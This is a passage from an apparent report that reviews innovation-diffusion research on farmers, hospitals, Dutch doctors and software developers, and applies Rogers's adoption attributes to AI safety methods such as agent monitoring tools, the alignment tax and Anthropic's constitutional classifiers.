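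In 1983, Rogers claimed that the five attributes explain 49 to 87 percent of the variance in rates of adoption. He drew on this study and others like it, including studies by Singh in Canada, Petrini in Sweden, and Fliegel and colleagues in the Punjab. Most of the respondents were commercial farmers in the United States, and the farmers made the ratings themselves.

The fewer practices a study compared, the less impressive 49 percent is. If a researcher uses five irrelevant attributes to predict the adoption rates of *n* practices, the attributes will on average seem to explain 5/(*n* - 1) of the variance by chance. With 20 practices that is 5/19, or 26 percent. With 11 practices it is 50 percent, which is above the bottom of Rogers's range. In a study of 20 practices, the standard correction would lower 49 percent to 31 percent, but 87 percent only to 82 percent. Some of the farm researchers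 also split relative advantage into narrower attributes, such as financial return and reduced discomfort, and each extra attribute increases the variance that would seem to be explained by chance.

A more serious problem is that most researchers collected the ratings after farmers had adopted. Suppose farmers rate the advantage of any practice they use at 6 and any practice they don't use at 4. A practice used by 20 percent of farmers then averages 4.4, and one used by 80 percent averages 5.6. Average ratings rise linearly with adoption, so perceived advantage seems to explain 100 percent of the variance in adoption. Yet the farmers who had not adopted a practice rated all of them equally, and perceived advantage may have had no influence on anyone's decision.

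Researchers can avoid this by collecting ratings earlier, as Ostlund did in a 1974 study of consumer products that were not yet on sale. They can also get ratings from people other than the adopters they are studying, as the researchers in the medical studies below did.

### Why the farm percentages are so high

The farm studies predict the *share* of farmers who adopt each practice, and averaging over many farmers removes most of the variation before the analysis begins. Rogers's 49 to 87 percent therefore does not show that attributes matter much more to farmers than to managers, among whom three attributes jointly explain 22 percent of the variance.

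Suppose 100 farmers consider four practices, and 20 of them adopt the first, 40 the second, 60 the third and 80 the fourth. If the number of adopters rises in exact proportion to a practice's simplicity, then simplicity explains 100 percent of the variance in the four adoption rates.

The same data can also be treated as 400 separate decisions, each scored 1 for adoption or 0 for refusal. Half of the decisions are adoptions, so the variance of the scores is .5 × .5, or .25. The four adoption rates differ from the average of .5 by -.3, -.1, .1 and .3. The average squared difference is .05, which is the variance between practices. Simplicity therefore explains .05/.25, or 20 percent, of the variance in the decisions. The other 80 percent comes from farmers making different decisions about the same practice.

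In this example, Rogers's 49 to 87 percent would become 10 to 17 percent of the variance in individual decisions. That still would not be comparable with the managers' 22 percent, which mostly concerns differences between firms considering the same innovation.

### Twelve medical innovations in 25 hospitals

Meyer and Goes (1988), in *Organizational Assimilation of Innovations*, directly compared the influence of innovations and adopters. They studied 12 medical innovations in 25 private, non-profit hospitals in and around a large Midwestern city, which gave them 300 combinations of innovation and hospital. The innovations included CT scanners, ultrasound imaging, laser surgery and intensive care for premature babies.

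For each combination, Meyer and Goes recorded how far the hospital had got by March 1981 on a nine-step scale. The scale ran from members of the hospital knowing about the innovation, through discussion, a formal proposal, approval, purchase and frequent use, to expansion or replacement with a newer model. They relied mainly on interviews with doctors, nurses, administrators and board members between 1976 and 1980, which they checked against official records for equipment that a hospital had bought. This scale is less crude than the measures of adoption that Downs and Mohr had complained about.

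They then added groups of predictors to a regression one at a time, beginning with the hospital's surroundings. The table shows how much additional variance each group explained.

| Group of predictors | Variance added |
|---|---|
| Surroundings: urbanization, income growth, patients on federal insurance | 4% |
| Hospital: size, range of services, market strategy | 6% |
| Leaders and staff: the chief executive's tenure and education, how recently the doctors trained | 1% |
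| Innovation: risk, skill required, observability | 37% |
| Fit between innovation and hospital, including the chief executive's support | 11% |
| Total | 59% |

The innovations' attributes explained 37 percent of the variation in adoption, compared with 11 percent for all the hospital characteristics together. Hospitals were more likely to adopt innovations that were highly observable, carried little risk and required little new skill.

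Meyer and Goes also used the same data to score each hospital by the number of innovations it had adopted. Hospital characteristics explained 74 percent of the variance in these scores, but only 11 percent of the variance in the 300 separate outcomes. Adding up over the 12 innovations removes the differences between innovations, just as averaging over farmers removes the differences between farmers. Earlier researchers had used such totals and therefore concluded that a hospital's size matters a great deal. Size does help predict which hospitals adopt the most innovations, but it does little to predict whether a hospital will adopt a particular machine.

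### How secure the 37 percent is

The significance tests in the hospital study treat the 300 outcomes as independent. But an innovation's attributes are the same in every hospital (an ultrasound image, for example, takes the same skill to read in each one), so the sample for testing the effect of attributes is really only the 12 innovations.

The published figures allow a stricter test. Every hospital could adopt every innovation, so the innovations' attributes are unrelated to the hospital characteristics. Since hospital characteristics account for 11 percent of the variance, differences between innovations can account for at most 89 percent. The three attributes explain 37 percent of the total variance, so they explain at least 37/89, or 42 percent, of the variance between innovations. This corresponds to a correlation of at least .64 across the 12 innovations.

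If the attributes were unrelated to adoption, about two in a hundred samples of 12 cases would show a correlation as large as .64, so the result is probably not due to chance. The study is good evidence that these attributes go with adoption, but it does not estimate the strength of the relationship precisely, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from .11 to .89.

The study also cannot show which of the three attributes matters, because they were so closely related that Meyer and Goes combined them into one scale. Diagnostic equipment such as ultrasound scored well because it is visible, safe and fairly easy to use, so the scale may reflect a general difference between diagnosis and surgery. The regression did not account for how long each innovation had been available. Hospitals had already bought the equipment in 75 of the 300 cases before the interviews began, and an innovation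 with a head start would have got further by 1981.

Seven medical school professors rated risk and skill, and a panel of experts classified observability by whether using the equipment meant moving blood samples, the machine itself, or patients. Because the raters were not the buyers, their ratings cannot reflect a buyer's wish to defend a purchase. However, a low risk rating may partly reflect early adoption, because the professors judged how far the medical profession accepted the equipment as safe and effective in 1978, and doctors are likely to accept equipment that many hospitals already use.

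The study's measure of compatibility is unusually objective because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the equipment. Meyer and Goes counted the doctors on each hospital's staff in 1976, giving three points for each one whose specialty used the equipment, two for each who regularly referred patients to such a specialist, and one for each who would benefit occasionally or indirectly. A hospital with five eye surgeons, ten regular referrers and twenty occasional ones would score 15 + 20 + 20, or 55, for a new cataract machine. With the other predictors held constant, a hospital one standard deviation higher on compatibility was .15 standard deviations further along the nine-step scale, a modest effect about half the size of that of the chief executive's support (.28).

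An innovation's attributes can change even when the innovation itself doesn't, as happened with CT scanners. State regulators feared that hospitals would buy too many, so they announced that they would authorize scanners at only six of the 25 hospitals. The restriction made the scanner a symbol of a modern hospital. Former opponents began to support buying one, and within four years 14 of the 25 hospitals had one. The machine was the same, but its relative advantage had risen, at least in prestige.

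### Recommendations to Dutch family doctors

Clinical guidelines let researchers compare more innovations, because each guideline contains many recommendations that doctors can follow or ignore separately. *Attributes of clinical guidelines that influence use of guidelines in general practice* (Grol, Dalhuijsen and colleagues, 1998) examined 47 recommendations from ten Dutch national guidelines on conditions such as acne, sore throat, high blood pressure and diabetes. For three months, 61 general practitioners filled in a form after each consultation to which one of the guidelines applied. They recorded 12,880 decisions, 61 percent of which followed the recommendation.

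The table gives the percentage of decisions that followed a recommendation, with the number of decisions in parentheses.

| Attribute of the recommendation | Followed when the attribute was present | Followed when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial, at odds with doctors' values | 35% (2,497) | 68% (10,383) |
| Vague and unspecific | 36% (2,280) | 67% (10,600) |
| Requires a change in routine | 44% (2,912) | 67% (9,968) |
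| Based on scientific evidence | 71% (3,841) | 57% (9,039) |

In Rogers's terms, a controversial recommendation is incompatible with values, and one that changes routine is incompatible with past practice. Vagueness has no exact counterpart among his five attributes. It overlaps with complexity, since a doctor may find a vague recommendation hard to apply, but a complicated recommendation can still be precise.

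Controversy, vagueness and a change in routine together explained 17 percent of the variance in compliance. Their correlations with compliance, calculated from the table with each decision coded as 1 or 0, are -.26 for controversy, -.24 for vagueness and -.20 for a change in routine. Squaring these gives about 7, 6 and 4 percent, which add up to 17, so the three attributes hardly overlap, as Grol and colleagues also found.

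The 17 percent is a share of the variance in individual decisions, so it is not directly comparable with Rogers's much higher range. With 61 percent compliance, the variance of the decisions is .61 × .39, or .24. If the recommendations' compliance rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, their variance is .25², or .06, which is 26 percent of the total. The three attributes would then explain 17/26, or about 65 percent, of the variance between recommendations, well within Rogers's range. The true standard deviation may be higher or lower than the assumed 25 points, but if it were below 20, the three attributes could not explain 17 percent of the variance in decisions.

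### Who judged the recommendations

Four of the article's six authors judged which attributes each recommendation had. Their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of .46 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They accepted a judgement when three of the four agreed, which happened 87 percent of the time, and settled the rest by discussion.

Three of the four judges worked at the Dutch College of General Practitioners, which had issued the guidelines, and one of them directed its guideline development. They may have known which recommendations doctors disliked or ignored, and called those controversial for that reason. The article mentions no attempt to keep the judges from knowing the compliance rates. The ratings of vagueness are less open to this objection, because a judge can see from the text whether a recommendation specifies which patients it applies to and what to do.

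The doctors joined because the project interested them and recorded their own behaviour, which might have raised compliance. An independent observer who sat in with four of them mostly agreed with their forms (kappa = .76). If doctors exaggerated their compliance equally for every recommendation, the 61 percent would be too high, but this would not have created a difference between vague and clear recommendations.

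### Many decisions, few recommendations

As with the hospitals, the number of decisions overstates the evidence. The comparison for scientific evidence covers 12,880 decisions but only 15 recommendations based on research and 32 that were not. If the decisions were independent, the 14-percentage-point difference would have a standard error of about 0.9. If we count recommendations instead, and again assume a standard deviation of 25 points in their compliance rates, the standard error is 25 × √(1/15 + 1/32), or about 8. The difference is then less than two standard errors, so it could well be due to chance.

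The result for controversy is more secure, even though fewer recommendations were controversial. If the controversial recommendations came up as often as the others, there were about nine of them. The standard error is then about 9 points, less than a third of the 33-point difference. The result for vagueness probably rests on about eight recommendations, and the result for a change in routine on about eleven. A designer can rely on the direction of these differences more than on their size, since two or three unusual recommendations could change the percentages considerably.

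Pooling compliance rates from published studies provides more recommendations to compare. In *Evaluating the Message*, Grilli and Lomas (1994) collected rates for 143 recommendations from 23 medical studies published between 1980 and 1991. This is three times the number in the Dutch audit, but recommendations from the same study share the same doctors and method of recording compliance. If rates within a study correlate at .3, for example, 143 recommendations in groups of about six provide about as much information as 56 independent ones. Pooling also makes it harder to distinguish an attribute's effect from differences between studies. If most of the complicated procedures came from studies with strict auditors, complexity would seem to reduce compliance even if it had no effect.

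### Following a recommendation without changing anything

Compliance with a guideline is an imperfect measure of adoption, because some decisions would have agreed with the guideline anyway. Grol and colleagues suspected that some of their recommendations described what doctors were already prepared to do. Suppose 67 percent of decisions agree with a recommendation that requires no change in practice, but 64 percent would have agreed without it. The recommendation has changed 3 percent of decisions. Another recommendation that raises compliance from 10 to 44 percent has changed 34 percent, although a single audit would show lower compliance with it.

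A study that measures compliance twice can separate these cases. *Attributes of clinical recommendations that influence change in practice* related the attributes of recommendations to compliance in 16 hospital gynaecology units in Scotland, both before and after the units received feedback from a national audit. An experiment would be better still, and Grol and colleagues called for controlled trials of different types of recommendation. Vagueness would be the easiest attribute to test, because researchers could send half the doctors a vague version of a recommendation and the other half a precise one.

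Other guideline research has added less than one might expect. *How can we improve guideline use?*, a review of about 15 years of publications, found only 18 eligible studies of the guideline features that health professionals want or that are associated with use, and little sign that the studies had built on one another. Some later work uses the attributes as a checklist. *A study of guidelines for respiratory tract infections*, for example, looked for six of them in three Swedish guidelines and then interviewed general practitioners about how they used the guidelines, so its data on adherence are self-reported.

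A survey of Dutch general practitioners, *Perceived barriers to guideline adherence*, supports the finding on routines. Of the 260 respondents, 35 percent said they had difficulty changing their routines to follow the national guidelines, while 14 percent said a lack of knowledge or skill made it harder. Doubts about the science cannot be the main obstacle, because 94 percent believed the guidelines had sound evidence behind them. The doctors put their own adherence at 77 percent, compared with 61 percent in the earlier audit. The two studies cover different recommendations and years, but the gap is a reason to prefer recorded decisions to self-reports.

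### Relative advantage, compatibility and complexity

These comparisons support compatibility more strongly than the other two attributes that Tornatzky and Klein picked out in 1982. Doctors followed recommendations that fitted their values and routines much more often than recommendations that didn't, and hospitals went further in adopting equipment that suited the doctors they already had. The hospital evidence is particularly valuable because it uses staff numbers recorded before most of the outcomes.

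The evidence for compatibility is weaker in the farm studies. Most found a positive link with adoption, but it was often not significant after controlling for the other attributes. Rogers thought this might be because compatibility is difficult to measure. An innovation can also be too compatible. Rogers describes a study by Hahn in which American social studies teachers rejected innovations that were too similar to what they already did, apparently because these offered no advantage.

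Among farmers, relative advantage has the most consistent link to adoption. The link was positive in almost every study that Rogers reviewed, but most of the ratings were collected after adoption. The medical studies provide little independent evidence. Meyer and Goes did not measure relative advantage. Grol and colleagues assessed a similar attribute, whether a recommendation helped doctors solve patients' problems and made the doctors' work easier. They found that it affected compliance less than controversy, vagueness or a change in routine did.

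The farm studies also show that different groups of farmers value different advantages. Kivlin and Fliegel found that small-scale American farmers were quicker to adopt practices that reduced discomfort, while profitability made no difference. Farmers in the Punjab cared more about social approval and less about financial return than dairy farmers in Pennsylvania did. Relative advantage predicts adoption, but a designer still has to find out which advantage the intended users care about.

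The evidence on complexity is weaker. In Kivlin's 1960 study of farm practices, complexity was more strongly linked to the rate of adoption than any other attribute except relative advantage. Singh and Petrini reported similar results, but Rogers considered the evidence far from conclusive. Complexity also affected compliance among the Dutch doctors, though less than vagueness did. Meyer and Goes measured the skill an innovation requires, but only as part of their combined scale, so its separate effect is unknown.

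The skill that an innovation required was a greater obstacle in hospitals where the typical doctor had trained longer ago. The same equipment can therefore be too complex for one hospital and manageable for another, and a single expert rating of complexity will not reflect the difference.

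## Software developers: methodologies, security tools and AI assistants

Most of the people who would use a new AI safety method in their daily work are software developers. In several studies, researchers have asked developers why they use some methods and tools and ignore others. These studies have weaker designs than the hospital study and the Dutch audit. Nearly all rely on questionnaires, and most cover a single innovation or type of tool.

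### A methodology that developers were told to follow

A software methodology prescribes the steps developers follow when they build a program. Some AI safety methods also prescribe steps. For example, a rule that engineers must test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it changes what they do and in what order, even if it gives them no new software.

Riemenschneider, Hardgrave and Davis studied 128 developers at a Fortune 1000 company that was introducing a custom methodology. According to a University of Arkansas press release, *RESISTANCE IS FUTILE*, the developers had previously worked without any prescribed process. They attended a presentation, trained for six weeks and then received written instructions to start using the methodology. Six weeks later they answered a questionnaire about their opinion of it and their intention to use it.

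In a 2002 article, the researchers used these answers to compare five models of why people accept a technology: Davis's technology acceptance model; a later extension of it, TAM2; Perceived Characteristics of Innovating, which uses Moore and Benbasat's scales; the theory of planned behaviour; and a model of personal computer use. Each model included at least one factor that helped to predict intentions, but none included all of the strongest predictors. Davis's original model, for example, leaves out compatibility.

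*Predicting Acceptance of Software Process* notes that combinations of such models have predicted acceptance better than any single model. Some of that improvement comes automatically from adding predictors, as with the extra attributes in the farm studies.

In *Investigating determinants of software developers' intentions to follow methodologies*, Hardgrave, Davis and Riemenschneider (2003) found that usefulness, compatibility, social pressure and the company's mandate directly influenced developers' intention to follow a methodology. The mandate had the weakest influence, and social pressure had an effect over and above it.

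*Don't Tell Me What To Do!*, by Hardgrave at the University of Arkansas, reports that complexity had little effect. But Weigel and colleagues' table of correlations lists -.56 for complexity in this study, twice their average across all studies. The other two correlations for the study are .63 for relative advantage and .73 for compatibility.

These results are consistent if simplicity worked indirectly, as in Davis's model, but through compatibility as well as usefulness. If it worked only through compatibility, ease of use would have to correlate with compatibility at .77 (.56/.73). That correlation could be lower if simplicity also worked partly through usefulness.

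Hardgrave also warned that a methodology can benefit the company in the long term but slow individual developers in the short term. Developers who are paid for individual performance may then lose money by following it, and he did not think benefits to the company could offset this. A safety method could put developers in the same position, because much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people.

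### How a requirement changes the correlations

Every developer in the study had received the same mandate, so the researchers could compare developers who felt more obliged with those who felt less obliged, but they had no group without a mandate. The weak effect of the mandate therefore does not show that mandates do little.

Suppose 90 of 100 developers use a methodology at a company that requires it, and 30 of 100 use it at a company that does not. Across the two companies, the requirement correlates with use at .61. Within either company, the requirement is the same for everyone, so it cannot correlate with use.

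The mandate in the study was also mild, since the company attached no reward or penalty to it. The researchers thought this might have weakened the mandate's influence. Hardgrave said earlier studies had found lower use of a technology where adoption was more voluntary.

Requiring people to use an innovation can also weaken the link between its attributes and its use. Agarwal and Prasad examined attributes and voluntariness together in a 1997 study of the World Wide Web with 73 participants. Weigel and colleagues list the study's correlations as .58 for both relative advantage and compatibility, -.49 for complexity, .32 for trialability and .14 for observability. Correlations like these could shrink under a requirement even if nobody's opinion of the innovation changed.

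Suppose that 50 of 100 developers like a testing tool. When they are free to choose, 35 of those 50 use it, compared with 15 of the other 50, so the correlation between liking the tool and using it is .40. The employer then requires the tool, and use rises to 48 of the 50 who like it and 42 of the 50 who don't. The correlation falls to .20. The developers who dislike the tool may now run it and ignore its warnings, but a yes-or-no measure of use would not show this.

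Opinions can still predict intentions when use is mandatory. Venkatesh and Davis tested TAM2 in *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model* (2000), using four systems in four organizations. Use was voluntary in two and mandatory in the other two. They surveyed users before the system arrived and one and three months afterward. The data from all four organizations supported the model, which explained 34 to 52 percent of the variance in intentions. But with 156 participants, an average of 39 per organization, the study could detect only large differences between voluntary and mandatory settings.

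### Five studies of software methods and tools

Weigel and colleagues did not report separate averages for developers, but their table includes seven studies of ways to develop software. Two of these have only one correlation each, and the other five have correlations for relative advantage, compatibility and complexity. In a different 1997 paper, Agarwal and Prasad studied Cobol programmers moving to the C language. Manns studied software patterns, which are reusable solutions to common design problems. Premkumar and Potter studied computer-aided software engineering, and Cho and Kim studied object-oriented technology, a way of organizing programs. The fifth is the methodology study by Hardgrave and colleagues. The last row of the table below weights each correlation by sample size.

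| Study | Sample | Relative advantage | Compatibility | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Prasad (1997) | 71 | .52 | .51 | -.43 |
| Hardgrave and colleagues (2003) | 128 | .63 | .73 | -.56 |
| Manns (2002) | 130 | .44 | .35 | -.27 |
| Premkumar and Potter (1995) | 90 | .66 | .08 | -.21 |
| Cho and Kim (2002) | 220 | .14 | -.07 | -.09 |
| Weighted average | 639 | .41 | .26 | -.28 |

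The averages for relative advantage and complexity are almost the same as for information systems in general (.42 and -.28). The average for compatibility is much lower, at .26 instead of .43, but this depends heavily on Cho and Kim's study, which supplies a third of the total sample. Without it, the averages are .56 for relative advantage, .44 for compatibility and -.37 for complexity.

Cho and Kim may have found weaker links because they studied assimilation, or how far a technology has become part of actual practice, while Hardgrave and colleagues measured intention. The averages also depend on how Weigel and colleagues matched each study's measures to Rogers's attributes.

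Weigel and colleagues' method gives an 80 percent credibility interval of about -.12 to .64 for compatibility, and narrower intervals for relative advantage (.16 to .67) and complexity (-.48 to -.07). These ranges are rough because they come from only five studies. The interval for compatibility suggests that a better fit with developers' work usually goes with adoption, but that a designer cannot count on it.

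Manns's study is the only one of the five with figures for trialability (.20) and observability (.40). Among its participants, observability was nearly as strong a predictor as relative advantage (.44).

Two other studies give some support to these results. Huisman's *Factors that affect the use and acceptance of systems development methodologies* tested fourteen possible influences on individual developers and found significant effects for relative advantage, compatibility, trialability, and support from managers and fellow developers. Hardgrave and Johnson's *Toward an information systems development acceptance model* surveyed 150 experienced developers about object-oriented development, and its model explained more than 60 percent of the variance in acceptance. That model drew on the theory of planned behaviour and goal-setting theory as well as technology acceptance, so the figure doesn't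 measure the importance of attributes alone.

### Security tools

In 1991 a programming error entered the X server, part of a widely used system for displaying windows on a screen. It could have let an ordinary user take full control of some computers. Developers found it 23 years later with cppcheck, a free program that checks code for mistakes. Cppcheck dates from 2009, but several older tools could have found the error before then.

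*Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools* (Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues, 2015) used this case to introduce a survey of why developers do or don't use security tools. Both security tools and safety methods are *preventive innovations*. Their benefit is that something bad does not happen, so a developer may never see evidence that they worked.

Witschey and colleagues adapted Moore and Benbasat's questionnaire and added questions based on their interviews with 42 developers. They first surveyed developers at 14 companies. Of the 194 who answered the question about use, only 64 used security tools even occasionally. To find more users, they then surveyed five mailing lists for users of security tools. They removed 313 responses that had taken less than five minutes, because many seemed to come from automated programs. Of the 61 people who remained, 59 used security tools.

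The researchers tested 70 questions on the company sample. After adjusting for the number of tests, they found that 39 correlated significantly with use. They asked the mailing lists only these 39 questions, then combined the two samples and calculated how well each question predicted use.

The results are odds ratios. Odds are the number of people who use a tool divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio is the factor by which the odds multiply with each extra point of agreement on a five-point scale. If a developer who neither agrees nor disagrees with a statement has a 50 percent chance of using the tools, an odds ratio of 4.46 raises the chance to 82 percent for a developer who agrees and 95 percent for one who strongly agrees. A ratio of 1.49 raises it only to 60 and 69 percent.

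The table gives some of the results. The last column measures how well each statement predicts use on its own, and higher values mean better prediction.

| What the developer agrees with | Topic | Odds ratio | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have seen what others do with the tools | Observability | 4.46 | .35 |
| My superiors expect me to use them | Company policy | 4.37 | .36 |
| They are cost-effective | Relative advantage | 3.95 | .20 |
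| They make my job easier | Relative advantage | 3.62 | .25 |
| I know how to try them out | Trialability | 3.18 | .24 |
| People who use them have more prestige here | Culture | 3.16 | .17 |
| They present results understandably | Complexity, reversed | 1.96 | .05 |
| Security is very important in my software | Concern about security | 1.49 | .05 |
| Insecure software would harm our users | Concern about security | 1.46 | .04 |

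Seeing other people use security tools predicted use much better than believing that security matters, which was among the weakest predictors. It was not the best predictor on every measure, since superiors' expectations had a slightly higher r². If the same holds for AI safety, developers who care about safety will not necessarily use safety tools.

Witschey and colleagues surveyed people from many organizations with different rules, so they could detect a difference linked to superiors' expectations that a study of one company could not. This explains the apparent conflict with the weak effect of the mandate in the methodology study. In Witschey and colleagues' earlier interviews, every developer who had to use security tools did so.

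### Whether seeing peers leads developers to adopt

The size of the effect of seeing peers use security tools is uncertain, mainly because Witschey and colleagues combined company developers with people on a mailing list for a security tool, two very different samples. People on the mailing list are almost certain to use a security tool and have probably also seen how others use it. Combining the samples can therefore create a correlation between seeing peers use tools and using one, even if there is none within either group.

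For example, take 80 company developers, 26 of whom use security tools (the same proportion as in the first survey), and the 61 list members, 59 of whom do. Suppose that all of the list members have seen others use the tools, and so have half of the company developers who use them and half of those who don't.

| | Use the tools | Don't use them | Odds of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have seen others use them | 13 + 59 = 72 | 27 + 2 = 29 | 2.48 |
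| Have not seen others use them | 13 | 27 | 0.48 |

When the two samples are combined, the odds of use are 5.2 times as high among people who have seen others use the tools, even though seeing others makes no difference within either sample. This ratio compares two groups, while the published ratio of 4.46 is for each point of agreement, so the two aren't directly comparable. But the result shows that the way the researchers recruited respondents could by itself produce a large effect.

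The link is probably not entirely an artifact, because each of the 39 questions had already correlated with use among the company developers alone. The ranking of the questions is less certain, because the two samples may differ more on some questions than on others.

Another problem is that Witschey and colleagues counted developers as frequent users if security tools automatically analysed their code whenever they submitted or built it. These developers may never have decided to adopt anything. If a company installs such a tool for everyone, its developers will tend to report that they use it, that their superiors expect this and that they have seen colleagues use it. The three answers would then be correlated because of one decision by the company.

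A safety check that runs automatically whenever an engineer submits code can reach engineers who would not have chosen to use it. Whoever decides what the system runs would still have to approve it.

Witschey and colleagues also combined all 39 questions in one model and removed the ones that added little. Seeing what others do remained the strongest predictor, with an odds ratio of 3.69, followed by making the job easier (2.91) and having one's code analysed automatically (2.67). None of the questions about concern for security stayed in the model.

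In this model, developers who said it was easy to observe others using the tools in their organization were less likely to use them (.34), although the same question on its own had a ratio of 3.36. The researchers suggested that having to overcome obstacles to discover a tool may encourage adoption, but they also considered that missing data might explain the result. Each company developer had seen only half of the pages on most topics, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the median answer. When they included only the two questions about observing others and left out people with missing answers, the negative effect shrank and was no longer significant. The negative effect should not discourage anyone from making a tool easier to observe.

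Complexity is again related to use in two ways. Developers who used the tools were more likely to say that the tools present results understandably, but also that their internal workings are complex (1.88). Users may see this complexity because they know more about how the tools work. A developer can benefit from a clear message about an error without understanding how the tool found it.

The survey also asked which sources developers trust for information about security tools. The median respondent trusted managers and other developers, was neutral about blogs and technical websites, and distrusted advertisements. Trust in managers may have been high partly because managers distributed the survey. Still, people who often learned about tools from managers were about as likely to use the tools as people who often learned about them from other developers (2.41 and 2.44).

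### AI assistants and existing workflows

Russo (2023), in *Navigating the Complexity of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, found that compatibility with existing workflows was the main driver of adoption, even though AI coding assistants give developers an obvious and immediate benefit. He built a model from 100 software engineers' answers to open questions, then tested it on data from 183 engineers. Perceived usefulness, social factors and personal innovativeness mattered less than he had expected.

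When engineers answered open questions about how AI tools compared with the way they already worked, 39 percent of the responses were about greater efficiency, 28 percent about help and support, and only 16 percent about similarity to current practice, such as one engineer's remark that using a language model is like using Google with less filtering. Much of what Russo classified as compatibility is thus close to relative advantage. If the 183 engineers understood the later questions in the same way, compatibility may have predicted adoption partly because it included usefulness.

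The complexity category has a similar problem. In the first survey, the most common concern in it was losing one's job or having one's skills lose value (25 percent). Others were over-reliance on the tools (16 percent) and data security (15 percent). These concerns are real, but a simpler interface would not address them.

More recent evidence also suggests that fit matters. For *Developer Perceptions and Adoption in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Looi (2026) surveyed 147 developers in October and November 2025, recruiting them through his own email and social media contacts. Because 67 percent already used AI coding tools often or always, he asked whether they intended to use such tools more.

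Looi's regression explained 29.5 percent of the variance in these intentions. The strongest predictor was how often developers already used AI for testing (standardized weight .38), followed by how easily the tools fitted into their workflow (.29). Security concerns slightly lowered intentions (-.17). Perceived code quality, cost, company policy and general interest had no significant effect once the other predictors were in the model.

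Looi's result only partly supports Russo's. The regression left out perceived productivity, which correlates with intention at .23 for coding and .32 for testing, so it cannot show whether ease of integration matters more than relative advantage. Ease of integration also mixes compatibility with ease of use, since a tool may be hard to integrate because it clashes with existing work or because it is hard to install.

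Fit also depends on the task. For *AI Where It Matters*, Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025) emailed 8,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers in July 2025 and analysed 860 usable responses. Developers rated several tasks on their value, their match with the developer's professional identity, how accountable the developer felt for the result, and their demands. They also reported how often they used AI for each task and how open they were to its help.

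These ratings predicted both openness and use. Developers already used AI heavily for core work such as coding and testing and wanted it to improve. They were also keen for help with chores such as documentation and operations, but wanted to limit AI's role in work built on relationships, such as mentoring.

This design has an advantage over most of the adoption studies because each person rated several tasks, which lets the analysis account for differences in developers' general enthusiasm for AI. That makes it closer to a comparison between innovations, although it compares tasks rather than versions of a tool. The sample excludes the 24 respondents who had never used AI tools, so it cannot show what keeps people from trying them.

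A designer could use the same approach before choosing where to put a safety check. Engineers who welcome an automatic check of a deployment script may resist one that evaluates their system design, even if both are equally accurate and fast.

### Perceived and measured advantage

All of these studies of AI assistants rely on what developers say about them. In Looi's survey, 60 percent of developers believed that AI saved them more than three hours on coding, but nobody timed their work. He notes that studies with objective measures have had mixed results for productivity and code quality, citing a 2025 paper by Becker and colleagues as an example.

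In a randomized trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, experienced open-source developers believed that AI tools had made them faster, but the recorded times showed that they had been slower. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to newer ones. But it shows that even experienced users can be wrong about whether a tool speeds up their work or slows it down.

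Such a mistake could arise when an assistant saves a developer 20 minutes of typing but adds 30 minutes of checking and correction, spread over an afternoon in short bursts. The developer notices the code appearing on the screen and remembers the typing saved, even though the work takes ten minutes longer overall.

Engineers could make the opposite error about a safety tool. Six ten-second interruptions a day take one minute, but an engineer may remember a day full of interruptions. If the tool also prevents a fault that would have taken an hour to fix, the engineer may never find out. The engineer would then rate the tool poorly for relative advantage, even though the time it saves offsets at least some of the time it takes.

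A designer therefore needs to measure both how much time the tool adds or saves and how much engineers think it does. The designer can measure the first by timing comparable tasks, with the tool switched on for a randomly chosen half, and the second by asking the engineers afterwards. Their beliefs may have more influence than the measured time on whether they keep the tool switched on. If the tool adds little time but engineers think it adds a lot, interrupting them less or showing them a record of the faults it has prevented may help more than making it faster.

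## Four AI safety methods compared by attribute

Safety methods, like security tools, are preventive innovations. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, argued that they spread rather slowly, partly because people usually have to act now to avoid an unwanted condition later, so the reward is delayed. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010), a book chapter on the same problem, gives low-salt diets, burglar alarms and flood insurance as examples of preventive measures that are particularly hard to get people to adopt.

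### Why safety methods start at a disadvantage

Suppose a tool that monitors AI agents costs a developer $1 million a year. If the chance of an incident that would do $200 million of harm is 2 percent a year, and the tool stops half of such incidents, it prevents an average of $2 million of harm a year (0.02 × 0.5 × $200 million), twice its cost.

The developer will have trouble seeing this benefit. Without the tool, 98 years in 100 pass without an incident, and with it 99 do. A developer who buys the tool and has no incident that year learns almost nothing about whether it works.

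Much of the benefit also goes to other people. If the developer would bear only a quarter of the $200 million, the tool saves the developer $500,000 a year, half of what it costs. A developer who understands the tool but counts only its own losses will turn it down. Explaining the tool better would not help, because the developer already rates its relative advantage accurately.

### The alignment tax

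The *alignment tax* is what a developer gives up in performance, money or time by using a safety method. Different forms of the tax affect different attributes.

A safety method directly loses relative advantage if it makes the model perform worse. The model may become less accurate or refuse more harmless requests, and customers may notice. Higher running costs also reduce relative advantage. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses "monitorability tax" for one such cost, the extra computing a developer pays for to get reasoning that is easier to monitor.

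Development effort affects both relative advantage and complexity. Three months of engineering is an expense for the company and a sign to its engineers that the method is hard to understand or use. If most of the effort goes into changing systems that already work, it also reflects poor compatibility.

Delay matters most when competitors are close behind. A two-week delay to a product with no rivals costs two weeks of revenue, but in a race the developer may lose its lead. Because the loss of relative advantage depends on what other companies do, a method that one developer finds acceptable can look ruinous to another.

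*Diffusion of Innovations and HIV/AIDS* (Bertrand, 2004) described HIV prevention measures in terms of Rogers's attributes. This section does the same for four AI safety methods whose costs and use developers have documented.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built *constitutional classifiers* to stop people from getting Claude's help with, for example, chemical weapons. A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. Anthropic's researchers write rules about what is allowed (the "constitution"), use a language model to generate example conversations from the rules, and train the classifiers on these examples. The classifiers check both what users ask and what Claude answers, and can stop an answer partway through.

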